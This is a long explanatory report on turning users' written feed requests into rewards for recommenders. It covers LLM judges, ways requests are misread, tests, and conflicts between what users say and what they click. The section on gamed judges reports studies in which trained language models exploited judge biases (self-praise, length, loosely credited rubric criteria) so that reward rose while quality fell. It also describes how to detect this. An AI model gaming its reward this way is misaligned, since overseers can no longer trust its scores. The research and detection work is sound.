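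*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) extracts principles from many people's comments at once. The method starts with the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another, because the choice alone could have too many explanations. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one because the other seems dismissive. A model trained only on the choice might learn that people want more detail.

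The method first uses a language model to rewrite each reason as one or more general principles. An embedding model then groups principles with similar meanings, and the language model summarises the most typical ones in each group. Finally, the system scores these summaries by how well they predict people's choices and keeps the best.

In a feed, the complaints "why is everyone shouting?" and "can't they discuss this calmly?" would probably fall into the same group and become the principle "Choose the feed with calmer discussion". The system could then test this principle against pairs of videos with known user preferences. Its designers would still have to choose whether to take those preferences from clicks or from surveys, because a principle about calm might predict survey answers well and clicks badly.

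Complaints also cover only what people have encountered. Bell and colleagues found that when people explained why they chose one reply over another, they focused on direct, helpful answers, but their general statements about AI raised safety and fairness much more often. The researchers therefore collect principles from both sources, and they cluster the general statements in a way designed to keep smaller groups' values represented. Feeds could have the same gap, since someone who never receives local news may not think to complain that it is missing.

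Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for wider use. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the preferred one put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. Principles that people prefer may therefore make little difference to benchmark scores.

### Which wording works

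Kyrychenko and colleagues tested how the wording of a principle affects the judge's choices. They used 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two replies. For each conversation, a language model judged which reply better fit each of 185 principles. Its choices matched people's preferences more often when a principle described behaviour instead of a character trait, and when it was phrased positively. For example, "most reliable" worked better than "least unreliable".

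The pattern reversed after training, when the models followed negatively worded principles well but positively worded ones poorly. A wording that helps the judge match human choices may therefore be harder for the trained model to follow. Developers of a feed would have to test both "more calm discussion" and "less shouting", first on the judge and then on the recommender. These results come from chatbots, so they may not apply to a system that chooses videos.

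Adding more principles doesn't necessarily help either. The team cut a set of 58 principles to 15 by using a statistical method to group those that overlapped. The model trained on the shorter list performed well on safety tests and kept its reasoning and maths abilities. Fewer principles would also make it easier to find which one caused an unwanted change in a feed.

### Reranking political posts

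Some of the closest experiments on social media feeds use written definitions to rerank posts without training the recommender. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took their definitions from eight political science measures of anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and distrust of other people. A system based on GPT-4 rated how strongly a post promoted each attitude and added up the ratings. The feed ranked high-scoring posts lower.

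The researchers used human ratings to test whether the definitions were useful before automating them. In an experiment with 1,380 American partisans, moving high-scoring posts down the feed reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement. Removing and replacing the posts reduced it by 0.20. Neither change lowered participants' engagement or their ratings of the experience.

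GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, and the reduction was again 0.25 in a second experiment with 558 people, in which GPT-4 did the rating. The study is unusually informative because it measured an effect on people as well as whether the posts matched a definition. But the participants saw a prepared feed of political posts, and the effect could be weaker in a normal feed, where politics may be a small share of the content.

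### Can people recognise their values in a feed?

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose what to promote in their own X feeds. They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's total is

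score = Σ weight × value score

For example, a user might set caring to 1 and power to −0.5. A post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets a total of 4 − 1 = 3. Posts with equal totals keep their original order.

GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual human rater. In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabeled versions of their feed, one in X's order and one reranked to promote a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the reranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% when the promoted value was caring, but 47% when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

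In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. With several weights, a post can rank highly for a reason other than the one the user has in mind. Similarly, a predicted like can outweigh a complaint in an engagement score.

People may also recognise a feed without wanting to use it. Reranking made every value more prominent on average, so people may have recognised the feed partly because its posts had become more opinionated. The researchers found almost no correlation between the new order and X's, and concluded that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion goes further than the correlation supports, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have almost no correlation with X's order.

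The 19 values include neither outrage nor local news. A system that used them would have to translate "less outrage" into some mixture of respect, tolerance and power, and the user might not recognise the result. The researchers suggest using natural language to express more complicated wishes, such as promoting caring only in political posts.

### A larger library of values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) address the shortage of options with a library of 78 values. They started with 145 values from six earlier lists. They removed those that a model couldn't judge from a single post, such as "diversity of content", which describes a whole feed, and merged those that tended to occur together. The remaining values include wisdom, humour and accuracy.

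Alexandria is a browser extension that collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed. GPT-4o-mini scores each post from 0 to 2 on the values the user has selected, and the extension reorders the posts by a weighted sum of these scores. This takes five to ten seconds. Checked against human ratings of 12 values, the model correctly identified whether a value was present 81.2% of the time.

Ten of twelve people interviewed preferred the full library to a single list of values. One of them noticed a lot of political posts after the first reranking, worked out which values might be responsible and adjusted them. Users can make this kind of correction because the values have names and the feed changes within seconds. They would not have this control if the same preferences were part of a recommender's trained weights.

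The team also ran an experiment that gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists. People with a shorter list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50. People with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they preferred more specific values such as tolerance and compassion. Some people with a single list described values they couldn't find in it, and the full library covered 55 of these 84 responses. The gaps included material wealth and specific cultural identities.

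People with the full library selected about 38 values on average, nearly half of the total. If recognition falls once someone changes more than one value, many of these users might struggle to tell what effect their choices had. A short conversation about a few posts might produce a more useful set of weights than a long list of sliders.

Like other rerankers, both systems can only reorder posts that X has already selected. Training the recommender on a judge's comparisons could help, because it could also affect which posts are retrieved. But fewer than half of the people with the full library used any given value in 61.5% of cases, so one fixed set of weights would suit few of them. The preference model would need each user's weights as an input, and the judge would have to compare feeds under many combinations of weights.

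## Misread requests, gamed judges and how to test for them

Systems that turn natural-language feedback into a reward use a language model to interpret the request and, usually, a judge model to score items against it. If the language model misinterprets the request, the recommender follows an instruction the user never gave. The recommender can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge by picking items that score well but don't suit the user. In both cases the reward can rise while the feed gets worse, so a platform that monitors only the reward won't notice the problem.

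### Five ways to misread a request

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Less politics" removes the town council along with the election adverts | The user dismisses posts the system allowed, or goes looking for posts it removed |
| Negation | "No films where the dog dies" brings more films about dying dogs | The unwanted topic takes up more of the feed after the request |
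| Expired request | "No spoilers until I've seen the finale" still hides the show a month later | The user searches for a topic that the feed is withholding |
| Over-application | "No more cake videos today" removes all cooking | Topics the user never mentioned lose ground |
| Filled gaps | "Something educational" brings only university lectures | Scores barely change when the system swaps in another user's profile |

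A request for "less politics" has no single correct reading. It might or might not cover a comedian's joke about a minister, or a neighbour's post about a strike that closes the school. A platform can measure this ambiguity by having several people or models label borderline posts. If the labels disagree, asking the user makes more sense than averaging them, which could produce a boundary that nobody had in mind.

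Negation errors are easier to catch because the recommendations change in the opposite direction from the one requested. InstructRec, for example, recommended more of a category after a request to avoid it. Counting the recommendations from that category before and after the request is enough to detect the error.

Recommenders often apply a request for too long or too broadly because the user's profile has no field for the request's limits. "Something for the kids tonight" specifies an audience and an end time, and a profile that records only "wants children's films" loses both. When the request was to hide a topic, the error can go unnoticed for a long time, since users can't click on posts they never see. Some will search for the missing topic, but others will assume nobody posts about it any more. To catch the error, the platform could ask "Still avoiding spoilers?" after a few weeks.

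A judge has to return a score even when the request says very little, so it fills gaps. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this can do in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. Without written criteria, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers to difficult questions 55.6% of the time. When it first wrote a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. Rubrics it wrote with sample answers to work from raised its accuracy to 66.8%.

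The team then refined the rubrics. A language model split any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers met, since such a criterion barely separates them. The method also discarded duplicates and any criterion that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Accuracy reached 73.3%. For a feed, this suggests basing the criteria for "less outrage" on posts the user has kept and rejected, instead of on the word "outrage" alone.

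A judge may also apply a general idea of quality instead of the user's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) uses pairs of answers that are both good by ordinary standards, but only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. On average, human raters gave the other answer at least 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. No reward model tested chose the right answer in more than 75.94% of cases.

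Most of these models didn't receive the user's profile, so they had to rely mostly on general taste. But adding a raw profile made standard reward models less accurate, because their training hadn't included such data. A platform therefore can't assume that a judge uses a profile just because the prompt contains one. It can check this easily by swapping in another user's profile. Chen and colleagues did something similar with VerRec, whose recommendations got worse when they gave it critiques from the wrong users.

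### How training finds a judge's weak spots

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies from one judgement to the next and tends to average out over many examples, but bias persists because it depends on a feature of the output, such as its length, a flattering tone or certain words.

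Suppose a judge scores two videos for "calm local news". The first deserves 0.6 and gets 0.6. The second deserves 0.5, but its caption includes the phrase "a respectful conversation", and the judge adds 0.2 for such captions, so it gets 0.7. Training makes the recommender more likely to show the second video, and then other videos with similar captions. The average score rises while the average quality falls. This is called reward hacking.

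In practice, nobody can observe true quality directly, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or the judge's bias. Wang and colleagues got around this by planting biases. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions, with one planted bias at a time.

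Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It could leave the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model learned to exploit a bias in the judge sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because ordinary learning made the feature more common. The same could happen in a recommender. Calm videos probably have more measured titles than angry ones, so a judge that overrates measured titles would look accurate at first, and training could exploit the bias early.

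Planted biases show that a model can exploit a flaw, but they don't show how often ordinary judges have one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges as they come. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking each criterion in a rubric. Three frontier models from different companies then rechecked the answers. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected:

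| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria were unmet according to all three models. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

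The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. The examples in the last column apply them to a request for calm local news:

| Judge's error | Share | What it could look like in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | A local shouting match passes because it is local |
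| Credits something that isn't there | 34.6% | A video passes as calm because its description doesn't mention shouting |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | A national programme about the decline of local newspapers passes as local news |

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

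Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded content that should appear in an answer, and less than 9% went to correctness and things to avoid. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A misleading video can name a local street, quote a resident and give a date, so a feed rubric that rewarded those details would have the same gap.

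### What gaming would look like in a feed

These experiments trained language models to write answers. A recommender picks existing videos, so it can't add praise or padding to them, but it can still learn which titles and captions score well with the judge. Creators can then write more like those. If putting "a respectful conversation" in the caption brings more viewers, some creators will add the phrase to videos of people shouting at each other.

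The risk depends heavily on what the judge receives. If it receives only the title and caption, it scores the creator's description of the video. Meta's separate check of *CLEAR* was harder to fool this way because its judge took the videos themselves as input. A less demanding check is to score a sample of videos twice, with and without their captions. If the scores of the most recommended videos fall sharply without captions, the recommender has probably learned to select videos for their captions.

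Another warning sign would be captions that converge on a few phrases, much as Google's topic generator came to repeat a few high-scoring words. The most worrying pattern is a judge score that keeps rising while dismissals and survey answers don't change.

### Choosing a judge, or combining several

The choice of judge can affect how much a model gains from training, though developers often treat it as a detail. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics under five different judges. Its HealthBench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The difference between the highest and lowest scores after training was about half the largest gain.

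Training with the judges also made answers longer. Before training, about 4% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% did. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share was 43%, and an explicit length penalty cut it to 0.2% without lowering the score. Developers can penalize other biases in the same way if they can identify and measure them.

For biases they can't name, Liu and colleagues combined two judges. Their method weights each judge by its confidence. Suppose one judge is certain that a video deserves a 4 for calm local news, while the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3. Each judge's weight is

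1 / (1 + variance of its rating)

This gives the certain judge a weight of 1 and the undecided one a weight of 0.5, so the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.67, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

The method also ignores outputs on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical experiments, an output whose two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points received the average reward of its group, so it gave GRPO no training signal.

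| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging alone gave a result between those of the two judges. Most of the benefit came from dropping cases where the judges disagreed, and the cut-off mattered a great deal. In a test on 1,000 prompts with Gemini and DeepSeek, a slightly stricter or looser cut-off did worse than none. On a science test, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference. But the ensemble cost only $4.46 in judge fees for a training run, compared with $18.42 for the larger GPT-4o, and produced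 a better model.

Dropping disagreements can also discard a correct verdict. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the answer argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In the set of runs that included this case, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases, so the disagreements mostly reflected one lenient judge rather than random error. If two judges of a feed disagree over what counts as "less politics", the platform can also ask the user.

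### Why testing needs a different judge

A model that has learned to exploit its training judge will do well on any test marked by that judge, because the test rewards the same bias. Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train some of their models and to mark HealthBench, so they marked the same answers again with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. These scores are percentages:

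| Judge used in training | Marked by GPT-4o-mini | Marked by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, best ensemble | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Scores fell most for the models trained with GPT judges. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were equally good training judges by the original marks, but DeepSeek was clearly better by the independent marks. A team that tested only with GPT-4o-mini could therefore have chosen the wrong judge.

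*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers with both the training judge and an independent judge every 20 training steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. It repeats the comparison because a single one at the end of training can't separate hacking from a difference in strictness. If the independent judge is always five points stricter, the gap between the scores stays at five. If the gap grows to twelve, the model is learning something that only the training judge rewards.

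Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. The weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested made the same kinds of error, so a platform also needs some human labels. It should report precision and recall on those labels, because accuracy can look impressive when few posts match a request, as with Shape Your Feed's 95.8%.

### Rewards taken directly from users

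A platform could avoid a gameable reward model by basing rewards on what users do. Kuaishou compared the two approaches in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender that generates video identifiers.

The direct reward came mostly from viewing time. Because people naturally spend longer on long videos, the system compared each view with the same user's views of videos of similar length. The top quarter of views in each training batch earned a reward of +1, videos that the user disliked earned −1, and the system ignored the rest. The alternative was a reward model that combined several predicted behaviours. The table shows live results for both, measured against the previous recommender:

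| Measure | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: user signals | Kuaishou Lite: reward model | Kuaishou Lite: user signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.16% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.50% | +0.17% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.8% | +4.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +11.3% | +4.0% |

Direct signals led to more time spent in both apps, Kuaishou's main goal, and more watch time in the main app than the reward model did. The reward model did better on watch time in the Lite version and on likes and comments in both apps. Each reward mostly improved what it measured. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the reward model took a lot of computation to run and could train on only about 1% of users.

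Kuaishou argues that user signals avoid reward hacking. Using them removes one model that the recommender could exploit, but viewing time is only a rough measure of satisfaction. The experiment also doesn't show whether a judge of written requests would do better or worse, because its reward model used only behaviour, not language feedback.

### Five tests, in order

A request can fail at several stages, and a poor final result doesn't show which one is to blame. It helps to test them in sequence:

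1. **Was the request understood?** Show users the stored preference and ask whether it is what they meant.
2. **Was it acted on?** Compare the feeds the same user would get with and without the request.
3. **Do the items fit?** Have people, or a judge that played no part in training, rate the items themselves.
4. **Does the effect last?** Repeat the comparison after days and weeks of ordinary use.
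5. **Does the user endorse the result?** Ask, once the user has lived with the feed for a while.

Suppose a user asks for less outrage and still gets shouting matches. The profile may list the request as "less politics", in which case it fails the first test. Or the profile may be right but the judge misclassifies the shouting as lively debate, which would show up in the third test. Retraining the judge would fix only the second problem.

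### Understanding users, real and synthetic

GISTBench, a benchmark by Fostiropoulos and colleagues, tests how well a model understands people's behaviour rather than their spoken requests. The model receives a list of videos that a person liked, watched or skipped, and must name the person's interests and cite evidence for each. A judge removes irrelevant citations. An interest counts as verified if enough evidence remains, such as two likes or three long views, without too many skips or dislikes.

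Models missed interests more often than they invented them. On the benchmark's synthetic users, 82% of the interest categories DeepSeek-R1 named were verified, but it found only 44% of those that any of the tested models could verify. Missing interests is the safer error for a platform, because users who see their profile can add what was left out.

The benchmark also provides some evidence on how well synthetic users represent real ones. To protect privacy, each synthetic user mixes the activity of at least ten people with similar interests. The team repeated the test with 593 real people, who had also listed their own interests in a survey. The scores below combine precision and recall:

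| Model | Synthetic users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.5 | 37.7 |

Of the eight models tested on both groups, GPT-OSS-120B came first on synthetic users and fourth on real ones. A platform that chose its model using synthetic users would have passed over three that did better on real users. Synthetic histories are probably easier because they pool evidence from many people and leave out users with little activity.

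The benchmark ranked the models in roughly the same order as a comparison with real users' own lists of interests, with a correlation of 0.67. But even for DeepSeek-R1, the most precise of the eight models, only 62% of predicted interests matched something the user had listed.

These results concern histories. The simulated users that tested RecBot and trained VerRec also had to express opinions, and there is less evidence about how well they do that. VerRec's simulator made sizeable errors even with star ratings, which are much simpler to predict than complaints. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also found that real people mention things that aren't in the prompt. A simulated user that works from the prompt would rarely do this, so success with simulated users may be weak evidence that a system can handle such requests. Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious failures before a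 live test.

### Did the feed move the right way?

SteerEval, by Zhou and Joachims, covers the second test. A language model writes a profile from 50 films that a MovieLens user has rated, and the researchers add a sentence such as "The user does not want to see movies where the dog dies". The recommender then ranks the same 100 films, half of which contain the topic, with and without the added sentence.

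The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings from a website where people report upsetting scenes. For each one, the researchers measured the chance that a random film with the topic ranked above a random film without it. A chance of 50% would mean that the topic made no difference to the ranking. The table shows how far a request moved that chance, in percentage points:

| Ranking method | Request for more | Request for less |
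|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| Similarity of embeddings | +6.4 | +4.7 |

With embeddings, asking for less of a topic produced more of it. RecBot avoids this weakness with negation by scoring unwanted attributes separately. With the language model, asking for less reduced 76 of the 94 topics, but the average effect was small. For films in which the dog dies, the change was about a tenth of a percentage point.

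A further experiment showed that much of this weakness came from missing information. The recommender had only each film's title and a short description, which may not mention the dog. When the researchers added a label for the relevant content warning to every film, the average effect of requests for less grew from 1.7 points to 17.2. The model had apparently interpreted the request correctly but lacked the information to identify which films it applied to. A platform with the same problem should improve its item descriptions before working on how it interprets requests.

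More forceful requests had a larger effect, and having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence to it, perhaps because rewriting removed contradictions. The researchers left out another 53 content warnings because the model refused or badly misread them in more than a quarter of its responses. It refused especially often when the request was to see more content about prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics.

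SteerEval also checks whether requests are over-applied. A request about dogs, for example, shouldn't change the order of films that have nothing to do with dogs. The test takes the film the user actually watched next and ranks it among 50 films that either all contain the topic or all lack it, depending on whether that film does. Requests for less of a topic moved the film by less than one place on average. Requests for more moved it down 3.4 places if it contained the topic and up about one place if it didn't.

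The requests all came from templates, and the 940 combinations used the same ten users. They also used a small 2024 model, so a newer system might do much better. SteerEval compares single rankings, so it can't show whether an effect lasts.

### Does it last, and does the user approve?

For the last two tests, the best-known example is still Mozilla's 2022 audit of YouTube. Volunteers shared what YouTube recommended to them through a tool called RegretsReporter, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. The data covered more than 560 million recommended videos. In the randomised part of the study, the buttons prevented the following shares of unwanted recommendations:

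| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the best button let through more than half of the videos one might expect it to stop, and similar videos came back over time. These figures are four years old and concern buttons, not written requests. The method is still valuable because it tracked real accounts over time and didn't depend on YouTube's own measurements.

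Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants. DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations. Such answers are essential but hard to interpret alone, because some people may miss a real change and others may credit a button for a change that would have happened anyway.

A blind comparison, like the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used, can separate the two. A platform could show users two unlabelled feeds, one that applies their request and one that ignores it, and ask which they would rather keep. Repeating the comparison a few weeks later would also identify users who got what they requested but no longer want it.

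## When words, behaviour and considered values disagree

Suppose a user asks for less outrage and the recommender interprets the request correctly, but the user still watches every angry video to the end. The recommender could keep following the request or treat the viewing as a change of mind. A better language model won't settle which is right, because the request is already clear. The uncertainty is about whether the request or the viewing better reflects what the user would endorse on reflection.

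### Two explanations for one contradiction

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, give two explanations for why users say one thing and do another. Users may not understand their own desires, in which case following their behaviour will produce good recommendations. Or they may want to break a habit, in which case following their behaviour will reinforce it. Click logs alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

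Behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour well, whereas people report their preferences unreliably. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found that people answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. The settings people choose can also depend on how a platform presents them. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

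A request also covers only a small part of what someone likes. A user who asks for less outrage hasn't mentioned jazz, gardening or how long a video should be, so the system has to learn those preferences from behaviour. That doesn't justify using behaviour to override what the user said about outrage.

The argument for trusting what people say over what they do is that they often act on impulse and regret it later. Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that the company's key measure, whether people watch films, can't distinguish value from addiction. They also list goals for which past behaviour is a poor guide, such as eating healthier food, changing one's taste in music and removing "hate-reads" from a social feed, which is close to asking for less outrage.

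### How a longer session can be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees a guest empty the bowl may refill it, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The user's expected benefit from a session and its expected length are

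benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, and W is the value of doing something else. After each item, q is the probability that the user still wants more, and p is the probability that impulse keeps them watching regardless. The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they watched after they wanted to stop. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

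The table applies the formulas to several feeds, with v = 1.4 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| More compulsive still | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

Two of these feeds keep the user for six items, but one improves on the original while the other halves its benefit. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing a platform can change, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The platform in their model wants to make users happy but mistakes session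 length for happiness.

The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. One objection is that people exaggerate their serious tastes and get more from a silly video than they admit. The model can account for part of this objection, because items that are harder to put down may also be more valuable, in which case the user's benefit can be highest at a moderate level of p. A request for less outrage therefore doesn't justify removing everything gripping from the feed.

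### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement ranking departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

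The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
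| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement wasn't a bad guide overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. This suggests that a platform should give requests more weight on subjects where clicks and ratings diverge. Facebook made a change of this kind in 2021, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite, when it stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares in ranking political posts.

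Milli and colleagues also built a feed from what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether its reader wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

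Following people's stated wishes could therefore make feeds more one-sided. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile one greatly reduced attacks without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The pool may also have contained few polite posts from opponents, since it held only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement. A platform that searched its whole catalogue might find more.

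The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered a single point in time on a platform that has since changed its algorithm. It also measured reactions to individual tweets, and a person might want to see each of ten angry tweets but still dislike a feed made up of them.

### Who decides how much a request counts

Weights such as CTRL-Rec's w_control determine how much a request can change a feed, and platforms have commercial reasons to keep them low. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These feeds dropped other parts of the ranking as well as engagement predictions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of those predictions. They do help explain why companies are reluctant to stop using engagement predictions.

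Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence suggesting that feeds that are less engaging at first can increase use later. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

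Platforms usually test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A platform that chose its request weight from tests this short could set it too low even for its own commercial purposes. It is also hard to tune the weight to user satisfaction, because most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect.

Longer tests wouldn't help with requests that reduce use permanently. Suppose 80% of requests ask for more of something, and honouring each one adds one minute of viewing a day, while the other 20% ask for less, and honouring each one cuts viewing by three minutes. On average, honouring a request adds 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 minutes, so a platform that uses one weight for all requests has a reason to honour them. If it can set separate weights for the two kinds, it gets more viewing time by obeying "more basketball" and ignoring "less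 outrage". Users would still see some of their requests work, so the pattern would be hard to notice.

Letting users set the weight would avoid this, but few would do so. Most platforms in the workshop reported that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One had raised participation as much as tenfold with techniques such as prompts and more visible controls. Even then, many people would keep the platform's default, as they did with like counts. A number between 0 and 1 also means little to users who can't see how it changes their feed, so a preview of both versions would be more useful than a slider.

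A user-set weight is another stated preference that the user may later contradict. Someone might set it high on Sunday morning and turn it down on Monday night to watch a fight. A platform could apply increases immediately but delay reductions until the next day. This would protect users from brief impulses, but it would also frustrate people who had sincerely changed their minds. The platform could let users choose the delay in advance.

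### What European law requires

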